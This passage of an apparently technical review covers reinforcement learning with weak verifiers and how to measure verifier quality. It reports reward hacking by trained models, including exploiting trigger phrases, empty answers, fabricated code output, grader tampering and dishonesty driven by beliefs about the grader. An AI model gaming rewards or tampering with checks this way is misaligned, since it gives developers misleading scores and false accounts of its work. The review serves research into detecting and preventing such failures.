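| 6 | 87% | 3% | 10% | 0.01 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 80% | <1% | 20% | −0.19 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 35% | <1% | 65% | −0.20 | 0.93 |
| 30 | 7% | <1% | 93% | −0.20 | 0.99 |

At first, training mostly replaces ordinary wrong answers with correct ones. Once few ordinary wrong answers remain, the ratio of answers with the phrase to correct answers grows by a factor of 1.22 per update. Accuracy starts to fall when $J$ becomes negative, as the theory of Rad and colleagues predicts. The average reward rises throughout, so a developer who watched only the reward would miss the fall in accuracy.

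In the long run, this policy produces whichever answer the verifier accepts most often. If the verifier's errors are random, a positive $J$ guarantees that this answer is correct. If the errors are systematic, a positive $J$ means only that the verifier accepts correct answers more often than the *average* wrong one. For training to be safe, the verifier would have to accept correct answers more often than any wrong answer the policy can find.

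Answers with the phrase take over in the example because the verifier rejects a fifth of the correct answers. If it accepted them all, both kinds of answer would grow at the same rate, and those with the phrase would level off at about 3 percent. In a language model, answers with the phrase could take over even then, because every question on which the phrase works reinforces the same simple habit, while learning to solve the questions may take much longer. This habit is much like the shared bias in Ding's model of collapse under majority voting.

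### Planted triggers

To test how verifier errors affect training, Egashira and colleagues added errors to an otherwise perfect verifier. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for up to 500 steps on sums with three to six decimal numbers. Before training, the models solved 20.6 and 16.2 percent of these problems, respectively.

| Error added to the verifier | Qwen pass@1 after training | OLMo pass@1 after training |
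|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random half of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts results within 10 percent of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer with a certain polite opening word | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer with a certain programming word | 0.6% | 2.0% |

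Random errors mostly slowed learning, but when the verifier rejected half of OLMo's correct answers, the model was still well behind after 500 steps. Systematic rejections did little damage because the models learned to avoid them. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer written in English. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo added repetitive English words that made the language detector misidentify the language.

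Systematic false positives did much more damage. The models learned patterns of behaviour along with the trigger words. After the polite opening, they usually reasoned correctly. After the programming word, they wrote code that they couldn't run and made up its output. Once nearly every answer contains a trigger, all the rewards are equal and learning stops, so the final accuracy depends on the behaviour the model learned with the trigger.

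To measure this in advance, Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's conditional advantage as the average advantage a perfect verifier would give the answers containing it. In the earlier group of eight, correct answers get an advantage of +1.29 and wrong ones get −0.77, so a trigger that appears in one correct and one wrong answer has a conditional advantage of +0.26. If it appears only in wrong answers, its conditional advantage is −0.77.

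They then trained 51 models, each with a different three-token trigger phrase. Phrases with a positive conditional advantage tended to make accuracy level off early. Phrases with a negative conditional advantage tended to cause collapse if they were common before training and to disappear if they were rare.

| Answers containing the phrase before training | Conditional advantage | Accuracy after training |
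|---|---|---|
| 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |

The verifier in the run that ended at 2 percent would have looked excellent before training. It accepted every correct answer, and at most about 16 percent of the wrong ones contained the phrase, so its $J$ was at least 0.84. In another experiment, a verifier that accepted near misses on only one side of the right result produced worse policies than one that accepted them on both sides, even though it accepted fewer wrong answers at the start. Egashira and colleagues suggest that the one-sided verifier trained the models to overestimate or underestimate consistently.

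A trigger also has to work reliably. When the programming word earned a reward only 80 percent of the time, training no longer collapsed completely. Qwen's accuracy began to fall but recovered after about 100 steps. At 50 percent, the models did not exploit the word, and training went almost as well as with a perfect verifier. This fits the example above, because the verifier always accepted correct answers. A trigger that sometimes fails earns less on average than a correct answer, so training should eventually favor correct answers.

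The policy must also be able to find the trigger to exploit a verifier error. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote the programming word during training, so that error didn't harm it.

Finally, Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty verifier with a perfect one on some steps. Doing this on one step in ten was enough to lift most of the plateaus, but preventing collapse required it on every second step. Even then, the models usually kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The faulty verifier then accepted every response, so only the perfect one provided a useful training signal.

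### Judges that accept empty answers

Policies can also find triggers that nobody planted, especially when the verifier is a language model. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which 94 percent of a policy's outputs became a single stock phrase that its judge accepted. In another, five of ten training runs on MATH problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge marked as correct. The other five did not, so whether a policy finds a trigger depends partly on chance.

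A test on ordinary answers would probably miss this weakness, because few answers are empty before training. Showing judges meaningless or formulaic text can reveal it. In one such test in the survey, the false positive rate averaged 80.6 percent for Llama-3-70B, 14.6 percent for GPT-4o and 6.0 percent for OpenAI's o1, and larger judges did not reliably have lower rates.

Other exploits look more like real answers. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team trained a model to predict how a computer system would respond to an agent's actions, and used another model to score the predictions. The trained model learned to add statements that an operation had succeeded and to repeat terms from the judging prompt. Both raised its scores without making the predictions more accurate.

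Gupta and Joshi report a study that planted eight biases in judges. Policies exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 steps, and never exploited the other two. Biases less closely tied to the task took longer to exploit.

The judge's general accuracy also matters. In another study in the survey, judges that were at most 81 percent accurate made a policy worse than it was before training, while those that were at least 92 percent accurate improved it. But accuracy on a fixed set of answers only roughly predicts how much a judge will help in training. One verifier that was much more accurate than a rule-based checker improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points.

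### Better answers are harder to judge

A judge can become less accurate even if the policy never finds a trigger, because a stronger policy makes errors that are harder to spot. Gupta and Joshi cite experiments by Zhou and colleagues in which a judge without the correct answers evaluated models of different strengths. Its true negative rate, the share of wrong answers it rejected, fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as the models got stronger.

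This means the FPR rose from 0.32 to 0.83. If the judge accepted 90 percent of correct answers throughout, its $J$ would fall from 0.58 to 0.07. If it accepted 80 percent, $J$ would end below zero.

Zhou and colleagues compared different models rather than successive versions of one model in training. A policy might change less during a training run than those models differ from each other, and if the same model were also the judge, its judging would improve too. The figures therefore show how training could weaken a judge, but they don't measure how much it usually does.

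The survey includes one measurement from actual training, in which a judge graded answers to medical questions against a list of criteria. Under a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers didn't meet grew from 39 to 65 percent. Under a strong judge there was no such trend. Even if a judge's error rates stay the same, mistakes make up more of the new credits as the policy runs out of criteria that it can easily learn to meet, so the increase doesn't prove that the weak judge became less accurate.

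### Leaky tests that did little harm

Some systematic errors have almost no effect on what a policy learns. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026), a preregistered study, trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 short Python tasks from MBPP, a standard dataset. In five runs, a program earned its reward by passing the dataset's original tests, about three per task. In five others, it had to pass a newer set of about 105 tests per task. Each run lasted 400 steps, and everything except the tests was the same.

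The original tests were known to let some wrong programs pass. Of the untrained model's programs that passed them, 15.3 percent failed the newer tests. Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that earned a reward during training but failed the newer tests, and found that about 48 percent were actually wrong. The rest failed for other reasons, including faults in the newer tests.

Training with the leaky tests gave 8.37 points more reward than training with the stricter tests, but the resulting models scored only 0.20 points lower on 292 held-out tasks. The 90 percent confidence interval for this difference ran from −0.42 to +0.74, well within the 1.5-point margin that Zhang had set in advance. The proportion of rewarded programs that failed the newer tests rose only from 14.5 percent in the first quarter of training to 15.2 percent in the last.

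The reward sometimes favoured errors. In about 12 percent of the groups in which any program passed the leaky tests, all the passing programs failed the newer tests. But no general exploit worked across tasks. A program that exploits a missing test on one task is usually no use on another, and on the task that produced the most wrong programs, all 55 wrong programs were different. Zhang also found that the untrained models already made most of the same mistakes. Training seems to have rewarded existing errors without teaching the model a new way to exploit the tests.

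The study had limited room to detect harm because, even with the stricter tests, the models improved by only 2 to 3 points on the held-out MBPP tasks and by less than 2 on the rest. The confidence interval includes a loss of 0.74 points, about a third of the average gain. Zhang draws no conclusions about larger models or much longer runs. Models trained on leaky tests did 1.6 points worse on held-out tasks whose original tests were leaky, but this result was exploratory and did not clearly replicate in two other model families.

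The result also does not show that program-based verifiers are safe in general. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments in which the policy could overwrite the program that graded it. In one, a small model ended up tampering with the grader in 99.9 percent of its attempts and solved only 1.2 percent of the problems. Overwriting a grader works on every task, which makes it the kind of general trigger that the leaky tests lacked.

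### Judging one's own answers

A policy that judges its own outputs could be especially vulnerable to verifier errors. The mistakes it makes most often may be the ones it judges correct, so its false positives may already be common when training begins. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, common triggers did the most damage.

Tests on fixed answers support part of this argument, since the models in *Verification Mirage* were more lenient towards their own errors. The reason is less clear. Zhang cites one study in which models preferred their own answers less when researchers disguised the style, and another in which they were more lenient towards actions that the conversation presented as their own. In a third, models showed no preference when judging revisions of their own drafts that a verifier had already approved.

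Zhang also tested two frontier models on their own wrong programs that had passed leaky tests. Both were poor at recognising the errors, but the comparison meant to isolate the effect of authorship was inconclusive. A model can miss errors in its own programs without recognising or favouring its own work. If it writes a wrong program because it misunderstands a rule, it may accept the same program from anyone.

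Other models often make the same errors. According to Gupta and Joshi, a panel of nine frontier judges provided only about as much information as two independent ones. Under the usual formula for equally correlated votes, $n/[1+(n-1)\rho]$, this implies an average correlation of $\rho \approx 0.44$ between the judges' errors. Replacing self-judgment with another model's verdicts therefore removes some shared errors but probably not most of them.

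Training experiments have not shown that self-judgment is clearly worse, and Rentschler and Roberts got similar results with judges from other model families. The strength of the judge seems to matter more. Gupta and Joshi report experiments by Plesner and colleagues in which a policy reached a best validation reward of 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter verifier and 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter one. None of these experiments compares a self-judge with an outside judge that started with the same $J$, which would be the fairest test of whether shared blind spots make training worse.

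Using the current policy as the judge adds another risk, because training then changes the judge too. *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) describes a small experiment in which Qwen3.5-2B rated its own answers from 0 to 9 without any criteria. The questions were mostly about the model itself. The 60 runs used the same starting model and the same questions in the same order, but they ended very differently. Some models claimed to have feelings, some wrote strings of hyphenated words, and at least one praised its own answer and announced a perfect score. The experiment shows that an unguided self-rating only weakly constrains what a policy learns, but it provides little evidence about mathematics or code, because many of the questions had no correct answer.

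### Reward-seeking as a learned trait

In the cases so far, the policy had to find an error by chance before training could reinforce it. A model that reasons about what its grader rewards might look for errors deliberately. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its beliefs about the grader change its behaviour. They took checkpoints from a run that trained OpenAI's o3 for capabilities, without safety training, and fine-tuned copies on invented documents about what the grader rewards. The models then had to choose between keeping a promise to be honest and completing a task. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87 percent of the time if the documents described a grader that rewarded task completion, and 9 percent if they described one that rewarded honesty. For an earlier checkpoint,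 the figures were 40 and 24 percent, so sensitivity to the grader seems to have grown during training. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a small replication on the open model Olmo 3, found no such effect, so this sensitivity may not grow in every model. A toy mathematical model in *Physics of RL* suggests that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, because it increases reward across many tasks. To make such arguments quantitative, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij and colleagues, 2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

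## Designing rewards when verification is weak

A trainer can measure whether a weak verifier is likely to help before training with it. The trainer has to test the verifier on the policy's own answers, and measure hard and easy prompts separately because a verifier that helps on average can still make the policy worse on some prompts.

### A measuring procedure

1. Sample eight answers from the current policy to each of about a hundred random training prompts.
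2. Label every answer by a method more reliable than the verifier, without looking at the verifier's verdicts.
3. Sort the prompts by the share of correct answers, and compute the TPR, FPR and $J$ for each level of difficulty.
4. Test each $J$ against zero, its value at chance.
5. Repeat with fresh answers during training. Some majority-vote runs collapsed within 180 steps, so a check every 50 steps is safer than one at the end.

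The amount of work depends mostly on step 2. If each question has a single final answer, knowing that answer is enough to label all eight attempts, but each proof or essay needs its own mark.

Suppose the policy is right 80 percent of the time on 50 easy prompts and 20 percent of the time on 50 hard ones.

| Prompts | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | $J$ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
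| Easy | 288 of 320 (90%) | 40 of 80 (50%) | 0.40 | 0.29 to 0.51 |
| Hard | 40 of 80 (50%) | 208 of 320 (65%) | −0.15 | −0.27 to −0.03 |
| All | 328 of 400 (82%) | 248 of 400 (62%) | 0.20 | 0.14 to 0.26 |

The overall $J$ is clearly positive, but on hard prompts the verifier rewards wrong answers more than correct ones. In the two-answer model of Rad and colleagues, accuracy on the easy prompts would at first rise about three times as fast as accuracy on the hard prompts fell. Average accuracy would therefore improve while the policy got worse at the problems it most needed to learn.

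These intervals do not account for the clustering of answers by prompt. If clustering makes the standard errors 50% larger, the interval for the hard prompts would then include zero, running from −0.33 to 0.03. The trainer would need about 113 hard prompts instead of 50 to restore the original precision.

Even within one level of difficulty, a verifier can score well just by recognising the harder prompts. A stricter measure compares only answers to the same prompt. If $k_i$ of the $G$ answers to prompt $i$ are correct and $J_i$ is the verifier's index on that prompt alone, then

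$$J_{\text{within}} = \frac{\sum_i k_i(G-k_i)\,J_i}{\sum_i k_i(G-k_i)}.$$

Each prompt's weight is proportional to the total advantage that a perfect verifier would give its correct answers, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Prompts with only correct or only wrong answers get zero weight. To test the result against chance, the trainer can shuffle each prompt's verdicts among its own answers a thousand times and count how often the shuffled value is at least as high as the real one. Shuffling keeps the number of acceptances per prompt the same, so a verifier can't beat chance on this test just by recognising hard prompts.

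None of this detects verifier errors that the policy's outputs have not yet triggered. The trainer should also run the verifier on empty answers and stock phrases, which are rare before training but can become dominant during it.

### Repeating the measurement

Fresh answers can make a good verifier look bad when success has several parts. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, consider tasks in which an answer must meet two conditions, such as putting the result in a box and getting it right. Suppose a trainer has a checker for the first condition and measures how well its scores predict overall success. If $q$ is the share of failed answers that nevertheless meet the first condition, then

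$$\text{AUC} = (1-q)\,A_{\text{own}} + q\,A_{\text{cross}},$$

where $A_{\text{own}}$ measures how well the checker separates successes from answers that break its own condition, and $A_{\text{cross}}$ how well it separates successes from answers that fail only the other one. A perfect box checker has an $A_{\text{own}}$ of 1 and an $A_{\text{cross}}$ of 0.5, so its AUC is $1-q/2$. As the policy learns to use the box, $q$ approaches 1 and the AUC falls towards chance.

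Cieślak and Łubiński saw this on GSM8K. Training raised the share of boxed answers from 42 to 98 percent, and the AUC of a learned box checker dropped from 0.92 to 0.51. The checker still ranked successes above unboxed answers 99.5 percent of the time.

A trainer who relies on a drop in a checker's score on its own condition might switch to a worse checker. In a test on short comments, where success meant showing neither annoyance nor gratitude, a checker for annoyance had an AUC of 0.68 on annoyance but only 0.44 on overall success. Mixing in a gratitude score lowered the AUC on annoyance to 0.57 but raised the AUC on overall success to 0.68. Retraining a checker on fresh answers carries a similar risk, because those answers may contain almost no examples of the fault it has to catch. In Cieślak and Łubiński's experiments, keeping old failures in the data prevented the damage. A trainer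 therefore needs fresh answers to see how the reward is working now, and old failures to test whether the checker would still catch them.

The labelled answers must also stay out of any tuning of the verifier. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a judge that rated code directories from 1 to 5. Another model tuned the judge by rewriting its instructions, leaving its parameters unchanged. The judge matched the reference rating exactly on 80 percent of the 15 directories in the tuning set, but on only 51.9 percent of all 54. If the 54 include those 15, it matched 12 of the tuning directories and 16 of the other 39, or 41 percent. Overfitting may not explain the whole drop. Engineers had rated the 15 directories, but a model calibrated on their ratings had labelled the other 39, so the 51.9 percent figure mostly measures agreement with that model.

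An earlier version of the same system replaced the judge's scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge's output became unreadable, and the software recorded a 3 for every directory. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points, so the system adopted the change. A comparison with chance would have exposed the problem, because a constant rating contains no information.

### Checks from programs and from existing text

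A program that can check the answer is usually the best choice, because it takes little compute and has the longest record of successful training. A program can also check part of a task, such as whether a completion rate in a report matches the source data, while a judge scores the prose. He et al. cite a method that checks a proposed integral numerically at sampled points, which is far easier than finding the integral. Proof checkers run in seconds, but someone must first translate the problem into formal language. If the translation is wrong, the checker can accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

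Ordinary text can also serve as an outside check, without new labels. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025), the model reasons about a passage and earns a reward if it predicts the actual next token. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) has the model predict longer segments, sometimes showing it the text on both sides of the missing segment. In *RLP* (2025), the reward is how much the model's reasoning raises the log-probability of the real continuation. If the probability rises from 0.2 to 0.4, the reward is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$.

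The supply of such text is enormous, but a model may have to write many tokens of reasoning to earn the reward for predicting one. The check is also indirect, because it only compares the prediction with the text. A sensible continuation earns nothing if the writer chose another, and predicting a false statement earns as much as predicting a true one. He and colleagues expect these rewards to keep working as models improve, because they depend on the text and not on the model's existing judgments. Their experiment did not test this, since it used the model's verdicts on Countdown puzzles.

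### Combining weak verifiers

Combining several weak verifiers gives a stronger one if their errors are independent. With three verifiers that each have a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.4, a majority vote has a TPR of 0.90, an FPR of 0.35 and a $J$ of 0.54, compared with 0.40 for each alone. Requiring all three to accept gives a $J$ of 0.45, but a policy can then exploit the reward only by finding a wrong answer that all three accept. If the three always make the same mistakes, $J$ stays at 0.40. Different language models often make the same errors, so a panel of them helps less than it would if their errors were independent.

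Combining different kinds of check should therefore help more. In Wahi's later system, fixed rules screen each proposed prompt before a language model reviews it, and the model can't overrule a rejection. Wahi counts 13 rejections or reversals in about fifty rounds, though the total includes the placeholder incident, which Wahi says only a person caught. The system also includes test cases that no honest attempt can pass. Agents with access to stored results had scored 47 out of 47 on a set that contained such a case by accident. When Wahi isolated the agents from those files, they scored 68.1 percent.

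### Rubrics that separate answers

A rubric replaces one overall verdict with a list of criteria. This makes vague tasks easier to judge, but scoring eight answers on ten criteria takes up to 80 judgments per prompt. Many of these can be useless to GRPO, because a criterion that every answer meets adds the same amount to every score, and that amount cancels out when GRPO subtracts the group's average.

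Some recent methods are designed to produce criteria that separate answers. The instructions in *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026) require each new criterion to describe behaviour that is common in successful runs and rare in failed ones. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) adds a criterion only if one of two sampled answers has a clear fault and the existing rubric can't tell them apart. Separating answers is necessary but not sufficient, since a criterion that favours long answers also separates them. Old criteria are worth keeping even when every answer meets them, because they matter again as soon as one answer fails them.

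A policy that writes its own rubric can get a high score by choosing criteria that are trivial to meet. *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) therefore also scores each answer against a reference rubric, so the reward is only partly self-supplied.

### Self-judgement as a small added term

A weak self-judge can refine an outside reward instead of replacing it. *StraTA* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained agents on simulated household chores (ALFWorld) and online shopping (WebShop), where a program determines whether each attempt succeeds. The model writes a strategy, acts, and then reviews the whole attempt, flagging steps that neither helped nor followed the strategy. Each flagged step's reward drops by 0.1. The review takes one extra model call per attempt.

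| Penalty per flagged step | ALFWorld success | WebShop success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.9% | 64.6% |
| 0.01 | 84.5% | 73.3% |
| 0.1 | 88.6% | 73.4% |
| 1.0 | 87.1% | 61.8% |

The best penalty clearly helped on WebShop but barely helped on ALFWorld. The largest penalty, equal in size to the reward for success, made the WebShop agent perform worse than it did with no self-judgement.

The model's judgment improved during training although it received no reward for judging well. Its agreement with GPT-5.5 on which steps deserved a flag rose from 72.6 percent at the start to 90.1 percent at step 50. The reported precision and recall imply that $J$ rose from about 0.44 to 0.80, so a smaller share of bad steps does not fully explain the change. But GPT-5.5 is also a model, and both could make the same mistakes.

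A small penalty can also have a large effect, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. When every attempt fails and the program's rewards are all zero, the self-judgement may be the only source of difference between the steps' rewards. If the model flags one of eight otherwise equal steps, that step's advantage is −2.65 whether the penalty is 0.1 or 0.001. This may be why a penalty of 0.01 worked as well as 0.1 on WebShop. A trainer who wants the penalty's effect to stay small can standardise the program's reward first and subtract the penalty afterwards.

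### Controlling which tasks enter training

Sometimes it is easier to check whether a question is sound than whether an answer is right. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested how far checking the questions can compensate for a weak reward. The same model, Qwen3-4B-Base, acts as a proposer that writes a short program and an input, and as a solver that predicts the output. A gate runs each program twice and admits it to training only if it works and gives the same output both times.

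The solver's reward is either a match with the program's real output or the share of its 16 answers that agree with each other. The proposer earns more when the solver fails, as measured against either the real output or the output the proposer claimed. Pu and colleagues ran the experiment in Python and in a simple invented language whose programs each return a single integer. Before training, the model scored about 14 percent in Python and 53 percent in the invented language.

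| Gate | Proposer's reward based on | Solver's reward based on | Python | Invented language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Real output | Real output | 71% | 61% |
| On | Real output | Agreement | 67% | 63% |
| On | Claimed output | Agreement | 67% | 60% |
| Off | Real output | Real output | 0.2% | 50% |
| Off | Claimed output | Real output | 0.6% | 58% |
| Off | Real output | Agreement | 0.2% | 38% |
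| Off | Claimed output | Agreement | 0.7% | 18% |

Rewarding agreement worked nearly as well as rewarding correct answers when the gate was on, but every Python run collapsed without it. Pu and colleagues conclude that whether self-play is stable depends on the choice of tasks, not the quality of the reward.

The Python results support this better than the others do. Reward quality did matter in the invented language, where ungated runs stayed near the starting score when the solver's reward used real outputs and fell well below it when the reward used agreement. Even in Python, the two factors are hard to separate. Removing the gate lets in programs that print something different each time they run, and their recorded outputs are not a reliable answer key, so the reward gets worse too. The gate is also an outside check, because it executes the programs, so although the gated runs show that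 a policy can learn from its own agreement on well-formed questions, they don't show that it can do without outside checks.

Pu and colleagues tested how strict the gate must be by letting in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the faulty programs, with agreement as the solver's reward. Accuracy at predicting outputs was 67.4 percent at $\varepsilon = 0$, 65.1 percent at $\varepsilon = 0.2$, and 0.4 percent at $\varepsilon = 0.4$. They note that the gate's Youden's index $J$ is $1-\varepsilon$, so accuracy collapsed at $J = 0.6$, far above zero. This does not contradict Rad and colleagues, because their threshold applies to verifiers of answers, not filters on questions.

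The gap between the solver's reward and its real accuracy on training tasks can be a useful early warning sign. At a leak of only 0.05, it jumped from 0.16 to 0.44 long before test accuracy fell. An average over several kinds of test can be misleading. At a leak of 0.4, this average was still slightly above its starting value, although the model had almost completely lost the ability it was training on.

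A trainer can also use a gate with a fixed set of questions. In the worked example, the trainer could use the verifier's reward on the easy prompts and save the answer key for the hard ones. Vote share can help sort new prompts without labels, but a question will be wrongly sorted as easy when a large majority of the model's answers agree on a wrong one.

### What laboratories report

DeepSeek now uses self-judgment in large-scale training. According to *DeepSeek V4 Arch Train* (2026), a technical summary of the company's DeepSeek-V4 model, the policy scores answers on tasks that are hard to verify, and training improves its answers and its judgments together. Kili Technology, a data company, says this reduces the need for human annotation but still requires evaluation data built around rubrics. People therefore still supply some of the standard the policy scores against. Neither this practice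 nor DeepSeekMath-V2, whose verifier learned from mathematicians' grades, is evidence that an untrained self-judge would be good enough.

### Tasks that nobody can check reliably

For some tasks, such as judging whether a research direction is promising, even experts can't label answers reliably. Few self-improving systems have targeted tasks without an answer key. A census of self-improving agents in *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) counts ten that rely on a score from a game or simulator and only three that rely on an expert rubric or review. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Hao Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists the quality of feedback and independent validation among the field's central constraints.

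One reason to use self-supplied rewards when verification is weak is the lack of alternatives. A model's judgment could also be better than chance even where nobody can confirm it. Short runs on small problem sets carry limited risk. In He and colleagues' experiments, majority-vote training on such sets did not collapse, and it sometimes helped even when the majority was wrong.

The main objection is that nobody can measure $J$ on these tasks. The reward rises whether the policy is getting better or only more convincing, and the errors most likely to survive are those that people can't see either. Good judgment on easier tasks is weak evidence of good judgment on harder ones, as the negative $J$ on hard prompts in the worked example illustrates. Qi and colleagues came close to testing this directly with Knights and Knaves puzzles. They first trained Gemma 3 4B on easy puzzles using the answer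 key. When they then trained it on harder puzzles, using its own verdicts gave at most about a fifth of the further gain that using the key gave.

Trainers can get some evidence about a judge without labelling the tasks themselves. They can measure $J$ on difficult problems that experts have already solved, keeping the answers hidden from the judge. They can use forecasts, which can be checked once the outcomes are known. They can also look for pairs of accepted answers that contradict each other, since at least one answer in each pair must be wrong. This last test gives a minimum number of false positives but can't show that $J$ is positive, because a judge could avoid contradictions by always accepting the same mistake. Hidden-answer problems are the most informative of the three, provided they resemble the real task. If the judge does no better than chance on them, trainers have little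 reason to trust its reward on tasks without known answers. If it does better, they can justify a short run with regular tests on problems that people can still check.
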